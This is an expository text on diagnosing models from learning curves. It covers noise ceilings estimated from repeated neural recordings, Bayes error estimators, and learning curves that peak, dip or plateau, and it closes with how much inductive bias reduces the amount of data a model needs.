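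The researcher could separate them by fitting B, but only because she happens to have the right richer class. She can also separate them without a model by playing the same sound several times. Because the sound is the same each time, differences between the responses measure the noise. Half the average squared difference between two responses to the same sound is 0.25 for the 50-input neuron and 0.65 for the five-input neuron.

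### Estimating the noise from repeats

Neuroscientists call the variance of a response over time its power. Each response to a repeated sound is the sum of a signal, which is the same every time, and noise, which differs. If the noise is independent from one repeat to the next, the average power of the single responses is the signal power plus the noise power. Averaging $R$ responses leaves the signal unchanged and divides the noise power by $R$. Solving these two equations gives

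$$\text{signal power} = \frac{R \times \text{power of the average response} - \text{average power of the responses}}{R-1}.$$

For example, suppose that 20 responses have an average power of 0.90 and that their average has a power of 0.14. The signal power is (20 × 0.14 − 0.90)/19 = 0.10, and the noise power is 0.80. The signal power is the most that any model of the sound could explain, a limit called the noise ceiling. A model that explains a power of 0.04 accounts for about 4 percent of the total power but 40 percent of the signal power.

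Simpler yardsticks give a different answer. If the researcher treated the average response as free of noise, she would divide by 0.14 and get 29 percent, because a twentieth of the noise power is still in the average. Another yardstick is the correlation between two responses to the same sound, which is 0.11 in this example. A perfect prediction of the signal would have a correlation of 0.33 with a single response, so even a poor model could beat this yardstick.

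The estimate stays unbiased even if the noise is stronger when the neuron responds strongly, or if it persists from one moment to the next. But any change that recurs at the same point in every repeat counts as signal, even if the sound didn't cause it.

### How linear the auditory cortex is

In *How Linear are Auditory Cortical Responses?* (2002), Sahani and Linden used this estimator to test the linear model of auditory neurons. They made 205 recordings from the primary auditory cortex of six mice and four rats under anesthesia. The animals heard one-minute sequences of random chords, made of 20-millisecond tones with random pitch, loudness and timing. They played a lower-pitched sequence 20 times and a higher-pitched one ten times, and kept the 92 recordings whose signal power was more than one standard error above zero.

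They fitted a linear model of the preceding 300 milliseconds of sound to each average response. For the lower-pitched sequence, the model had 720 weights to fit to 3,000 time steps. They then made upper and lower estimates of the best linear model's performance. The upper estimate was the share of the signal power that least squares captured on its own training data. The lower estimate came from cross-validation, which tests each fit on a part of the recording that it did not use. For these fits they used a method that shrinks unhelpful weights, because plain least squares predicted new data poorly.

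The upper and lower estimates are too far apart to be useful for a noisy recording. The upper one can exceed 100 percent, and the lower one can fall below zero. Sahani and Linden therefore plotted both estimates against the noise level of each recording, fitted a line to each and extended the lines to zero noise. This method estimates performance without noise for recordings of the same length, whereas extending a learning curve estimates performance with unlimited data.

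At zero noise, the upper estimate was 40 percent and the lower one was 18 percent. If the neurons had been linear, both should have been close to 100 percent.

The gap between the estimates is also evidence against the linear model. With 100 examples and no noise, model B would capture all of the signal on both training and new data. S would capture 62 percent on its training data and 58 percent on new data, because the part of the signal that S can't represent still disturbs its weights. Sahani and Linden similarly explained that a model from too weak a class can only approximate the true function near the sounds used for fitting, so it does worse on other sounds.

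The 40 percent training score probably overstates how much of the signal the best linear model captures. If the part of the signal that the linear model can't represent behaves like independent noise, 720 weights fitted to 3,000 time steps will fit about 24 percent of that part. A training score of 40 percent would then mean that the best linear model captures about 21 percent of the signal. For the higher-pitched sequence, which needed about 360 weights, the same calculation gives 32 percent.

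Sahani and Linden also tested their method on spikes simulated from the fitted linear models, with negative firing rates set to zero. Both estimates were close to 100 percent, so the method did not cause the low scores.

They then slightly extended the model by adding a flexible curve that converts the linear prediction into a firing rate. This added only 3 percentage points on average, so most of what the linear model misses must come from something else, such as interactions between frequencies.

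Extending a trend line across neurons to zero noise assumes that noisy and quiet neurons are about equally linear. If the noisier neurons were less linear, the line would give the wrong value. Sahani and Linden checked that the scatter around the lines was consistent with a single population. They also warned that neurons might respond more linearly to other sounds.

An experiment published in 2004 tested natural sounds, including animal calls and environmental noises. The experimenters recorded the voltage inside 22 neurons in the auditory cortex of rats and analyzed the 19 that responded reliably. On average, the linear model captured 39 percent of the signal power for the sounds used in fitting and 11 percent for sounds left out. These figures are close to those for random chords, although the recording method and the sounds differed.

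The 11 percent alone is weak evidence against linearity, because errors in estimating the weights also affect it. The training figure is more informative, since it is roughly the most that any linear model could achieve. It is not a strict limit, because the experimenters fitted the weights with a penalty, which lowers the training score. The noise ceiling was also partly a guess, because six cells had only one response to each sound, and for these the experimenters assumed that noise made up half of the power. The score varied a good deal from sound to sound, and on some the linear model captured as little as 7 percent even in training, which is hard to explain by a lack of data.

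### When there are no repeats

Most datasets have no repeated cases. A hospital can't admit the same patient twice in the same state, so its records contain one outcome for each patient. For classification, statisticians call the irreducible error the Bayes error. If $\eta(x)$ is the probability of "yes" for a case with inputs $x$, the best possible rule picks the more likely answer and is wrong with probability $\min(\eta(x), 1-\eta(x))$. The Bayes error is the average of this probability over all cases.

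One way to estimate it is to treat similar cases as if they were repeats. The nearest-neighbor rule gives a new case the label of the most similar training case. With unlimited data, the two cases have practically the same $\eta$, so the rule is wrong whenever two independent labels disagree, which has probability $2\eta(1-\eta)$. Thomas Cover and Peter Hart showed in 1967 that for two classes, the Bayes error lies between this error rate $E$ and

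$$\frac{E}{1+\sqrt{1-2E}}.$$

If $\eta$ is 0.9 for half of the cases and 0.6 for the other half, the Bayes error is 0.25. The nearest-neighbor error is 0.33, from which the formula gives a lower limit of 0.21 on the Bayes error.

*Automatic Feasibility Study via Data Quality Analysis for ML* (Renggli, Rimanic and colleagues, 2020) describes Snoopy, a system built on this formula. A user supplies a dataset and a target accuracy, and Snoopy reports whether the target is realistic. It measures the nearest-neighbor error on several representations of the data, most of them from networks already trained on other data. It then converts each error into a lower limit and reports the smallest limit.

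Three biases affect the result:

- With limited data, the nearest neighbor may not be very similar, which makes the estimate too high.
- Converting the inputs into another representation can lose information, which also makes it too high.
- The formula gives a lower limit, which makes the estimate too low.

Taking the smallest value is safe as long as the first two biases outweigh the third for every representation. In the experiments by Renggli and colleagues, this condition seemed to hold unless the labels were extremely noisy. They advise more caution when Snoopy classifies a target as unrealistic, because the dataset may be too small or the representations too poor.

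The estimator therefore has a learning curve of its own, and the number of examples it needs can grow exponentially with the number of inputs. *Bayes Error Rate Estimation in Difficult Situations* (Wheat, v. Mohrenschildt and Habibi, 2025) tested several estimators on simulated data with a known Bayes error. Nearest neighbors were by far the most accurate, but they needed at least 1,000 examples per class to bring the 95 percent range of their errors below 5 percentage points, and 2,500 with only four inputs. A researcher with 640 inputs and too little data to fit a linear model can't expect a useful estimate from the raw inputs. The estimate will probably be too high, which would make a wrong model look as if it had reached the lowest possible error.

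Bayes error estimators are difficult to check on real data because nobody knows the true Bayes error. Renggli, Rimanic and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Bayes Error Estimators on Real-World Datasets with FeeBee*, proposed adding a known amount of noise to the labels. Replacing each label with a uniformly random one with probability $\rho$ raises the Bayes error $\beta$ of a two-class problem by exactly $\rho(0.5-\beta)$, for example from 0.10 to 0.30 when $\rho$ is 0.5. A good estimator's output should rise by about the same amount.

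However, FeeBee can't precisely determine the original Bayes error. It penalizes an estimate only if the estimate is below the value expected for an original Bayes error of zero, or above the value expected if no model could beat the best known one. All estimates between these limits get the same score. The range is narrow when the best known model's error is near zero, but wide when its error is high, which is when the researcher most needs a precise estimate.

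### Asking several people

If several people label each case, their answers can replace repeats. Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2022), in *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?*, estimate the Bayes error from soft labels, which give the probability of "yes" for each case instead of a single answer. They take the smaller of the probabilities of "yes" and "no" for each case and average over the cases. The method needs no model and doesn't use the inputs, so the number of input variables doesn't affect it. With exact probabilities for 1,000 cases, the estimate is within about 0.02 of the true value with 95 percent probability.

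Nobody knows the exact probabilities, though, and the share of people who answer "yes" is only an approximation. With few labelers it makes the estimate too low, because a small group may agree by chance on an ambiguous case. For a single type of case, the expected estimates are:

| Probability of "yes" | Best possible error | Estimate with 3 labelers | Estimate with 50 labelers |
|---|---|---|---|
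| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| 0.7 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

With one labeler per case, the estimate of the error no model could remove is always zero. Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration*, proved that the estimate is never too high on average, and that its bias shrinks quickly with more labels per case when few cases are close to evenly split. For the 10,000 small photographs they studied, sorted into animals and other things with about 50 labels each, the bias is at most 0.003.

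A larger problem is that the labelers may not have worked under the same conditions as the people who made the original labels. On the same photographs, Ishida and colleagues found that a neural network had a lower error than the estimated Bayes error, which should be impossible. The original labels came from the search terms used to find the pictures, before they were shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. The 50 labelers saw only the shrunken versions and were less certain, so the estimate based on their answers was too high for the original labels. When Ishida and colleagues scored the network against labels drawn from those answers, its error was about equal to the estimate or slightly above it.

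Ushio and colleagues correct for such distortions using one label per case from the original source. They assume that the soft labels rank the cases correctly, even if the probabilities are wrong, and adjust the probabilities to fit the original labels without changing the ranking. Soft labels that are right only on average can still give the wrong Bayes error. If half of the cases are certainly "yes" and half certainly "no", labeling every case 0.5 is right on average but gives a Bayes error of 0.5, when the true value is zero.

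Later work extends the method to other measures of performance. The error rate tells us little when one class is rare, since a rule that always predicts "no" is 99 percent accurate for a disease that affects one person in 100. Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2026), in *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC*, give estimators for the highest possible AUC and the lowest possible average of the two classes' error rates. *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (2026) covers cases where some mistakes are worse than others, but its estimators are biased.

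### Disagreement between people

People may disagree about a label because the case is ambiguous or because someone made a mistake. Only the ambiguity limits how well a model can predict a carefully given label. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (Inoshita, 2026) estimates the irreducible share of error for a classifier that recognizes emotions in short texts. The estimates range from 38 to 103 percent, depending on the estimator, although the true share cannot exceed 100 percent. The dataset averages only 3.4 labelers per text, and with so few, some methods underestimate the ambiguity. Treating every disagreement as ambiguity overestimates it and can make a classifier look as good as possible when it is not. Inoshita considers it safe to claim only that at least about 33 percent of the error is irreducible.

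Inoshita cites simulations showing that a model can exceed the rate at which people agree with each other, which some researchers treat as its ceiling. Suppose three quarters of people would give a text one label and the rest would give it another. Two random people agree 62.5 percent of the time, while a model that always gives the more common label agrees with a random person 75 percent of the time. Treating the correlation between two neural responses as the ceiling is the same mistake.

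The limit also depends on how finely the labels divide the cases. The best systems for choosing the dictionary sense of a word in a sentence now reach 94 to 95 percent on a standard test. In *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026), three lexicographers reviewed 363 of the items, and the paper found that much of the remaining disagreement concerned distinctions that the dictionary makes but the task does not require. On hard items, a leading model agreed with the lexicographers about as well as they agreed with each other. A coarser list of senses would probably lower the irreducible error without any change to the model or the sentences.

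### The ceiling depends on the inputs

Repeats and nearest neighbors can give different but correct estimates of the irreducible error for the same data. Suppose the researcher has recorded only five of the 50-input neuron's inputs. Two sounds that match on these five can differ on the other 45, so comparing nearest neighbors gives an irreducible error of 0.65. Repeats of the same sound match on all 50 inputs and give 0.25. A model that receives only the five inputs can't get below 0.65, so she should use that figure to judge whether a different function of them would help. The limit for a model that receives the whole sound is 0.25, which she should use to test the theory that only these five properties matter.

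The noise variance estimated from repeats isn't a lower limit on error for models that use something besides the sound, such as the animal's alertness. Sahani and Linden point out that variation between repeats may reflect real changes in the animal's internal state. If alertness contributes 0.15 to the noise variance of 0.25, a model that also receives a measure of alertness could reach an error of 0.10 and score above the noise ceiling.

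Transforming the existing inputs can't lower the irreducible error. Renggli and colleagues note that any fixed transformation of the inputs leaves the Bayes error the same or raises it, because it can't add information. But a transformation can greatly lower the approximation error. Holdgraf, Rieger and colleagues (2017) explain in *Encoding and Decoding Models in Cognitive Electrophysiology* that a linear model of the raw sound wave can predict responses in the auditory nerve but does much worse in the auditory cortex. A linear model of the power in each frequency band predicts cortical responses better, although that power is computed from the same sound wave.

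The same caution applies to an estimate for peer review. Ishida and colleagues estimated that the lowest possible error in predicting which papers ICLR, a large machine learning conference, would accept was between 6.8 and 9.6 percent from 2017 to 2023. They calculated this from each paper's average review score, weighted by the reviewers' confidence. It is therefore the limit for a model that sees only this score, and a model that also read the papers and the written reviews might do better.

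## Learning curves that stall, rise or drop late

An estimate of the irreducible error helps only if the researcher also knows the floor of her learning curve, the error it approaches as the data grows. To extrapolate to the floor from the measured part of the curve, she assumes that each increase in data lowers the error by less than the one before. But on some curves the error rises to a peak and falls again, rises and never recovers, or stays level for a long time and then drops.

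### Peaking

The errors given so far for model B start at 60 examples, and to the left of that point its curve has a peak. With fewer examples than inputs, infinitely many settings of the 50 weights fit the training data exactly. Standard software usually returns the one with the smallest sum of squared weights. For that choice and at most 48 examples, the formula of Belkin and colleagues gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{test error}] = \Big(1-\frac{n}{50}\Big) + 0.25\Big(1+\frac{n}{49-n}\Big).$$

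The first part is the share of the signal that $n$ examples leave undetermined, and it shrinks steadily. The second is the noise, including the noise that the fit absorbs into its weights, and it explodes as $n$ approaches 50:

| Training examples | 10 | 24 | 40 | 48 | 52 | 60 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test error of B | 1.11 | 1.01 | 1.56 | 12.29 | 12.75 | 1.64 | 0.51 |

From 49 to 51 examples the expected error is infinite. With 50 examples and 50 weights, exactly one setting of the weights fits the data, and it also fits the noise in every outcome. For some training sets, this requires very large weights. With fewer examples the learner can choose small weights, and with more examples the noise begins to average out. B needs 68 examples to get below its error with 24.

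Researchers call this peaking, or sample-wise double descent. Loog and Viering (2022), in *A Survey of Learning Curves with Bad Behavior*, trace it to a linear classifier studied in 1989. They point out that peaking can occur even when the class contains the best possible predictor, as B's does, so a rise near this point isn't evidence against the hypothesis. For the auditory neuron with 640 weights, the peak would be at about 640 time steps. A researcher with slightly fewer time steps could see her model get worse as she records more.

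A penalty on large weights prevents the peak. With the best penalty for each sample size, B's expected error falls with every added example and is about 0.64 at 50 examples.

To the right of the peak, B's error falls steadily even without a penalty. In *On Learning-Curve Monotonicity for Maximum Likelihood Estimators*, Sellke and Yin (2025) give similar results for several correctly specified models, with proofs produced by OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro. One case is a multivariate normal distribution with unknown mean and covariance. If the learner picks the parameters that make the training data most probable, each new example improves the average fit, and by less than the one before. The guarantee starts at the sample size where the expected error becomes finite, so it doesn't rule out a peak at smaller sizes. The counterexamples that prompted their work used misspecified models.

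### Dipping

In dipping, the error gets worse with more data and doesn't recover. Suppose half of all cases are "yes" and have an input value of 1. The other half are "no", and 95 percent of these have the value 0 while 5 percent have the value 100. The learner averages each class's training values and assigns a new case to the class with the closer average.

If the training set has both classes but no case with the value 100, the "yes" average is 1 and the "no" average is 0. The learner then misclassifies only the rare cases, for an error of 0.025. In a training set of up to 100 examples, one rare case pulls the "no" average above 1. Every case with the value 0 is then closer to the "yes" average, and the error jumps to 0.475. Larger training sets are more likely to include a rare case. The expected error falls from 0.50 with one example to 0.10 with six, then rises to 0.20 with 20 and 0.44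 with 100, and approaches 0.475 as the training set grows.

A perfect predictor exists, but the learner can only split the values at a single threshold, so no member of its class gets every case right. The best threshold, however, has an error of only 0.025. A researcher who compared the floor of 0.475 with the irreducible error of zero would correctly conclude that the class is wrong but would greatly overestimate how wrong it is.

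Loog and Viering consider dipping possible only if the class is misspecified and the learner optimizes something other than the score plotted on the learning curve. Here the learner computes averages, while the curve shows the error rate. Such mismatches are common because the error rate is hard to optimize directly. A researcher who sees a dip should therefore try a different training objective before giving up the hypothesis.

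Error can also rise with more data when the objective matches the score. Suppose a researcher fits a line through the origin by least squares. Nearly all cases have input 1 and outcome 1, but one in 1,000 has input 10 and outcome 0. The expected squared error rises from 0.101 with one example to 0.118 with 70, then falls toward 0.091. It rises at first because a larger training set is more likely to contain a rare case, which has 100 times the weight of a common one in the fit. In *Minimizers of the Empirical Risk and Risk Monotonicity*, Loog, Viering and Mey proved that for any sample size, some data source makes a linear model's expected error rise beyond that point.

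### How often real curves misbehave

In *LCDB 1.0*, Mohr, Viering and colleagues (2023) measured the learning curves of 20 standard classifiers on 246 datasets. They concluded that error curves are largely monotone (error doesn't rise with more data) and convex (each equal addition of data reduces error by less than the last), and mostly free of peaks.

Yan and colleagues disputed this with LCDB 1.1, which covers 28 learners and 265 datasets with 25 repeats at each training size. Each size is about 9 percent larger than the last, compared with 41 percent in the older database, so narrow peaks are easier to see. For each curve, they found the pair of sizes with the largest rise in average error and tested whether that rise was larger than chance would produce across the repeats. Picking the largest of many differences makes false positives more likely, so they divided the 5 percent significance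 level by the number of pairs. They tested convexity in the same way, using sets of three sizes and checking whether the middle error lay above a straight line between the outer two.

On 72 curated datasets, 14.3 percent of the curves were badly behaved, failing at least one of these tests. Peaks appeared in 4.4 percent and dips in 7.1 percent. In the older database, 8.1 percent of the curves were badly behaved by the same tests. Chance alone could account for up to 5 percent, but the strict correction probably misses some real violations.

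The share of badly behaved curves differs greatly between learners. Across all 265 datasets, it was 1.5 percent for decision trees, 27.9 percent for multilayer perceptrons (basic neural networks), 37.7 percent for linear discriminant analysis, and 58.1 percent for support vector machines with a sigmoid kernel, whose curves mostly dipped. The NeurIPS conference version by Yan and colleagues adds four newer learners, including CatBoost and TabPFN v2, both at 1.5 percent, and the neural network TabNet, at 74.3 percent.

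Some of the causes are familiar. Linear discriminant analysis peaks where the number of examples roughly equals the number of inputs, as B does. The multilayer perceptron's peaks are largely an artifact of the software, which trains in batches. At certain training-set sizes, the last batch contains only one or a few examples, which disrupts training. Rescaling every input to the same mean and spread cut the perceptron's rate from 29.2 to 6.9 percent on the curated datasets but made little difference for most learners.

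Yan and colleagues ran the learners with the software's default settings, so they don't know how much of the bad behavior tuning would remove. Tuning may remove much of it for some learners, since the best penalty removes B's peak. The number of true dips is also uncertain, because an error that is still high at the largest measured size might fall again with more data.

Irregular curves also make the floor harder to estimate. When Yan and colleagues fitted a four-parameter power law, the typical squared error was more than ten times as large for non-monotone curves as for monotone ones, even at the training-set sizes used for the fit.

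### Sudden drops after a plateau

A curve that stays flat and then drops is the most serious problem for diagnosis, because the plateau looks exactly like a floor.

Suppose each of the 50 inputs is either high or low, with all combinations equally likely. The response is "yes" if an odd number of inputs in some fixed group are high. The researcher has correctly guessed that the rule is of this kind, called a parity function, but doesn't know which inputs belong to the group. Her class contains one function for each of the $2^{50}$ possible groups, including the true one. Her learner picks at random among the functions that fit all the training examples.

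Every wrong parity function is wrong on exactly half of all cases, however similar its group is to the true one. Getting one input wrong is as bad as getting all of them wrong, so partial knowledge doesn't help. Each new example eliminates about half of the remaining wrong functions. After 40 examples, about a thousand are left, and the learner almost certainly picks one of them. Counting the remaining functions gives the expected error:

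| Training examples | 40 | 45 | 48 | 50 | 52 | 55 | 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test error | 0.500 | 0.485 | 0.390 | 0.195 | 0.059 | 0.008 | 0.0002 |

A researcher who stopped at 40 examples would see a flat curve at chance level, although her hypothesis is exactly right. Linear regression on the same data would also do no better than a constant guess, and more data wouldn't help, because no single input is correlated with the response when the group has two or more members. The test errors up to 40 examples therefore can't distinguish the right class from the wrong one.

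She can at least test the same learner on simulated data. It also fails on 40 examples generated from a parity function, so the plateau is no evidence against her hypothesis.

Haussler and colleagues explain sudden drops by the number of functions at each level of error. Gradual learning needs many functions with small errors, which can still fit the training examples for a while after the examples have ruled out the worse functions. The parity class has no functions with small errors.

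A more ordinary class can also have few nearly correct rules. Haussler and colleagues studied linear yes-or-no rules in which every weight is either +1 or −1. With 1,000 inputs, almost all of these rules are wrong about half the time. Only 1,000 rules differ from the true one in a single weight, and each is wrong on about 2 percent of cases. By the time the examples have eliminated the many rules with moderate errors, they have eliminated these few as well. For a large number of inputs $N$, the bound on the error falls slowly at first and then drops to zero at about $1.448N$ examples.

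They then removed the true rule from the class, along with the rules most similar to it. The drop became smaller, and it disappeared once the best remaining rule had an error above about 1.2 percent. Noise in the inputs had a similar effect, removing the drop at an error of about 2 percent. These results are upper bounds, not exact curves, but they suggest that such a drop needs a nearly correct class and data with little noise. Neural recordings are very noisy, so the drop may be less likely there.

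### Thresholds in neural networks

Recent theoretical work finds similar thresholds in neural networks. It usually studies a network trained on examples labeled by another network of the same form, so the model class is correct by construction. According to *Statistical mechanics of extensive-width Bayesian neural networks near interpolation* (2025), the learning network's weights begin to align with the other network's only above a critical amount of data. In some cases the error stays constant up to that point and then suddenly drops. But in a network analyzed in *Continuous Specialization Transition in the Soft Committee Machine with ReLU Activation* (2026), the error stays at about 0.091 up to the threshold and then declines smoothly.

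*Statistical physics of deep learning* (2025) finds that before the threshold, such a network predicts as well as the best quadratic approximation of the target, so it looks like a model that can represent only quadratic functions. In some cases, the training algorithms tested in the paper stayed at this level even when there was enough data for a better solution. More data might not end the plateau in those cases, because the problem is the optimization.

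*Attention Head Specialization* (2026) derives such thresholds for attention heads, the parts of a language model that determine which words in a text influence one another. It also connects them to sudden drops in error during training. When each training step uses new examples, the number of steps and the number of examples grow together, so a threshold in one appears as a threshold in the other.

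Grokking, the best-known sudden improvement in neural networks, happens over training time, but it also depends on the amount of data. *Grokking as Dimensional Phase Transition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes the usual pattern. A network reaches nearly perfect accuracy on its training examples while its test accuracy stays at chance, and much later the test accuracy suddenly jumps. *When Data Falls Short* (2025) summarizes an explanation in which a network can fit the same examples either by memorizing them or by learning the underlying rule. Learning the rule is slower but more efficient, which implies a critical dataset size below which networks only memorize. A network that has learned the rule can even lose it if it continues training on too small a dataset.

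Above the critical size, the jump comes sooner with more data. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) reports that for networks learning modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock, the time until the jump is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the amount of data. Doubling the width of the network shortens that time by a factor of only 1.2.

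If this relation holds, too little training can create a false plateau in the learning curve. Suppose a network needs 10,000 passes over the full dataset before its test accuracy jumps. With half the data, it would need about 41,000 passes. A researcher who trains for 20,000 passes at every dataset size would find chance-level accuracy up to about 71 percent of the data and a sudden improvement above that. With longer training, the improvement would appear at a smaller size. She should therefore check whether a plateau changes with more training before interpreting it.

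Sudden drops seem to be rare in ordinary datasets. Yan and colleagues knew of no earlier example on real data, but found a few among their multilayer perceptrons. Rescaling the inputs consistently removed these drops, which suggests that the training procedure caused them. The clearest examples come from exact rules, such as parity and modular arithmetic, that are useless until the learner has them completely right.

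### Does the shape reveal the learner?

Novikov (2026) argues in *Learning Curves in Natural and Artificial Systems* that the shape of a curve, even one that falls smoothly, depends mainly on how often the learner meets different situations and much less on the learner.

His simplest example is a learner that answers correctly only in situations it has met before. If there are $K$ equally common situations, its error falls exponentially, as $e^{-n/K}$. If a few situations are common and many are rare, so that the frequency of the $k$-th most common one is proportional to $1/k^2$, the same learner's error falls as $1/\sqrt{n}$. The classical VC bound for a class that may not contain the true rule also falls as $1/\sqrt{n}$, so a curve with this slope could come from either many rare situations or a class that lacks the true rule.

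Novikov writes that a power law can also come from averaging many exponential curves with different speeds, or from a fitting procedure that corrects some parts of the error much faster than others. He concludes that the curves are practically indistinguishable and that researchers should not infer a learner's internal mechanisms from them.

Haussler and colleagues showed that the true rule can change the shape of a bound on the error even when the class of rules and the distribution of the inputs stay the same. They studied rules over $N$ yes/no inputs that answer "yes" when every input in a chosen group is "yes". If the true rule answers "yes" to everything, the bound drops suddenly at about $\log_2 N$ examples. If it answers "no" to everything, the bound falls gradually.

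The test for a wrong hypothesis, however, is the level of the curve's floor, not its shape. Beyond their peaks, the curves for S and B have the same form, and both approach their floors as $1/n$ at large sizes. S is recognizable as wrong only from its floor of 0.65, which is above the irreducible error of 0.25. Novikov splits the error in the same way and identifies the approximation error with the limit of the curve. Comparing two models on the same data also removes the influence of the environment, since the situations are the same for both.

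This answers the objection only in part, because the floor can depend on things other than the class. In one version of Novikov's model, the learner sometimes forgets. If it masters a situation with probability 0.09 at each encounter and forgets it with probability 0.01, it levels off at 90 percent correct, however long it learns. A network trained with a constant step size can also level off above its best possible error, by an amount proportional to the step size. The researcher can test for this by halving the step size and checking whether the floor moves.

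The objection also applies whenever she has to extrapolate the floor, because she must then assume a shape for the curve. Novikov notes that exponential and power-law curves can be told apart only over a wide range of sample sizes.

Comparing the simple model with a richer one, as with S and B at 500 examples, avoids the extrapolation, but only if the richer model already predicts well. The comparison can't help in the parity example with 40 examples, where even the right model predicts at chance.

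## Flexible models, for which a wrong assumption costs data instead of accuracy

Model S is recognizable as wrong because it can't use 45 of the 50 inputs, which gives it a floor of 0.65. Suppose the researcher holds the same belief less strictly. She fits all 50 weights by least squares, but for each of the 45 inputs she considers unimportant, she adds a penalty of 1,000 times the squared weight to the sum of squared errors. This model, soft S, can represent the true function. The penalty stays the same while the sum of squared errors grows with every example, so its influence fades and the floor is 0.25, the irreducible error. The formula for kernel regression also covers this case and gives the approximate errors of soft S:

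| Training examples | S | Soft S | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.710 | 0.668 | 1.639 |
| 100 | 0.685 | 0.619 | 0.505 |
| 500 | 0.657 | 0.441 | 0.278 |
| 2,000 | 0.652 | 0.299 | 0.256 |
| 10,000 | 0.650 | 0.254 | 0.251 |
| no limit | 0.650 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

Soft S needs about 2,000 examples to reach an error of 0.30, and B needs 301. A researcher with 500 examples can correctly say that soft S has too little data, because about 1,500 more would bring it to the target. She can also correctly say that soft S rests on a wrong assumption, because B has already reached the target with the same data. Both explanations describe the same gap between the two learning curves.

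Diagnosing a model from its learning curve, as described earlier, assumes that the class has a fixed best member, whose error is the curve's floor. Large neural networks and many kernel methods can approximate almost any function, so their best member is close to the best possible predictor whatever the researcher assumed. Many researchers also enlarge their networks as the data grow, which keeps changing the best member. In either case, researchers can't detect a bad assumption by comparing the floor with the irreducible error.

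B and soft S differ in their inductive bias, which is whatever makes a learner prefer some functions to others that fit the training data equally well. S has the same preference as soft S, but no amount of data can override it. A flexible learner with a bad inductive bias needs more data to reach the same accuracy.

A bias can also speed up learning. The researcher was right that the five favored inputs matter most, but her penalty of 1,000 was too strong. With a penalty of about 28, the expected error at 100 examples is 0.39, well below the errors of both S and B. She could find this value by tuning the penalty on held-out data. In a neural network, the bias comes from the arrangement of the layers, the training procedure and the starting weights, so there is no single number to tune.

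### A layered task that some networks learn much faster

A learner that assumes nothing about the task needs quadrillions of examples if it has 50 inputs that can each be high or low. Assuming only that similar inputs have similar outcomes helps little, because the number of examples needed still grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Real tasks must therefore have some further structure that successful learners use.

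Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues (2023) studied one such structure in *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data*, using an artificial task called the Random Hierarchy Model. It imitates the way a picture contains a face, a face contains eyes and a mouth, and an eye contains edges. Suppose there are eight classes and three levels. Each class can appear as any of eight different pairs of high-level features, each high-level feature as any of eight pairs of middle-level features, and each middle-level feature as any of eight pairs of input symbols. An input is a string of eight symbols, and there are $8^8$, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. The rules that link the levels are random, and the network is trained only on the strings and their classes.

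Cagnetta and colleagues define the sample complexity $P^*$ as the smallest training set with which the test error is below a tenth of the error of random guessing. With eight classes, guessing is wrong 87.5 percent of the time, so the target is 8.75 percent. The labels contain no noise, so the irreducible error is zero. For deep networks, they found

$$P^* \approx n_c\, m^L,$$

where $n_c$ is the number of classes, $m$ the number of versions of each feature and $L$ the number of levels. With eight classes and eight versions, this gives:

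| Levels | Symbols per input | Examples needed by a deep network | Possible inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 512 | 4,096 |
| 3 | 8 | 4,096 | 16.8 million |
| 4 | 16 | 32,768 | 280 trillion |

A deep network's sample complexity grows as the cube of the input length, so doubling the length requires eight times as many examples. The number of possible inputs grows exponentially with length. Cagnetta and colleagues found that two-layer networks trained on tasks with two levels needed a number of examples proportional to the number of possible inputs, even to reduce their error to 70 percent of the error from guessing.

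Even deep networks whose architecture matched the task needed exponentially many examples when Cagnetta and colleagues trained them in the "lazy" regime, where the weights barely move from their random starting values and the network acts like a kernel method with fixed features. All the networks in the study were large enough to fit their training data perfectly, so the failures came from how they generalized.

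The formula for $P^*$ follows from how a network can discover the rules. Because the rules are random, a given pair of input symbols is more common in some classes than in others. Within each class, pairs that stand for the same feature are equally common, so a learner can find these interchangeable pairs by counting. The true differences in frequency have a relative size of about $\sqrt{mv/m^L}$, where $v$ is the number of different symbols. With $P$ examples, the chance error in the counts has a relative size of about $\sqrt{n_c m v/P}$. The two are equal when $P = n_c m^L$, and with fewer examples the chance error hides the differences.

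Two further experiments support this explanation. Cagnetta and colleagues found that swapping interchangeable pairs in the input stopped affecting the trained networks' internal activity at about the training set size where the networks learned the task. When they altered the rules so that every pair was equally common in every class, deep networks performed close to chance even when trained on more than 90 percent of all possible inputs. The parity function is a special case of this altered task.

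Cagnetta and colleagues also used the formula to estimate the sample complexity of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Assuming three levels and 5 to 15 versions of each feature, they got between 1,250 and about 34,000 examples, which they consider comparable to what modern networks need. Nobody has measured the number of levels or versions in photographs, so the agreement is weak evidence for the formula.

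A two-layer network trained on 100,000 examples of the three-level task would probably have an error close to guessing and show little sign of improvement. A researcher might wrongly conclude that two-layer networks can't represent the task. She would still be right to give up on the two-layer network, since it would need millions of examples, while a deep network needs about 4,000.

### How many examples an explicit model replaces

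An explicit mathematical model of the data is the strongest kind of inductive bias. *A model is worth tens of thousands of examples* (Dagès, Cohen and Bruckstein, 2023) measures how many examples a neural network needs to make up for not having such a model.

In their first task, the learner has to recover a signal of 32 numbers from a blurred and noisy copy. The explicit model is the Wiener filter, a linear formula that follows from the known blur, the noise level and the correlations within the signal. It needs no training examples. Because both the signals and the noise are Gaussian, no method can have a lower average error, so the filter's error of 1.743 is the irreducible error. Dagès and colleagues compared it with a single linear layer and with small convolutional networks:

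| Training examples | Linear layer | Network with three convolutional layers |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.204 | 20.395 |
| 100 | 2.295 | 4.911 |
| 1,000 | 1.811 | 2.167 |
| 10,000 | 1.751 | 1.869 |
| 100,000 | 1.748 | 1.771 |

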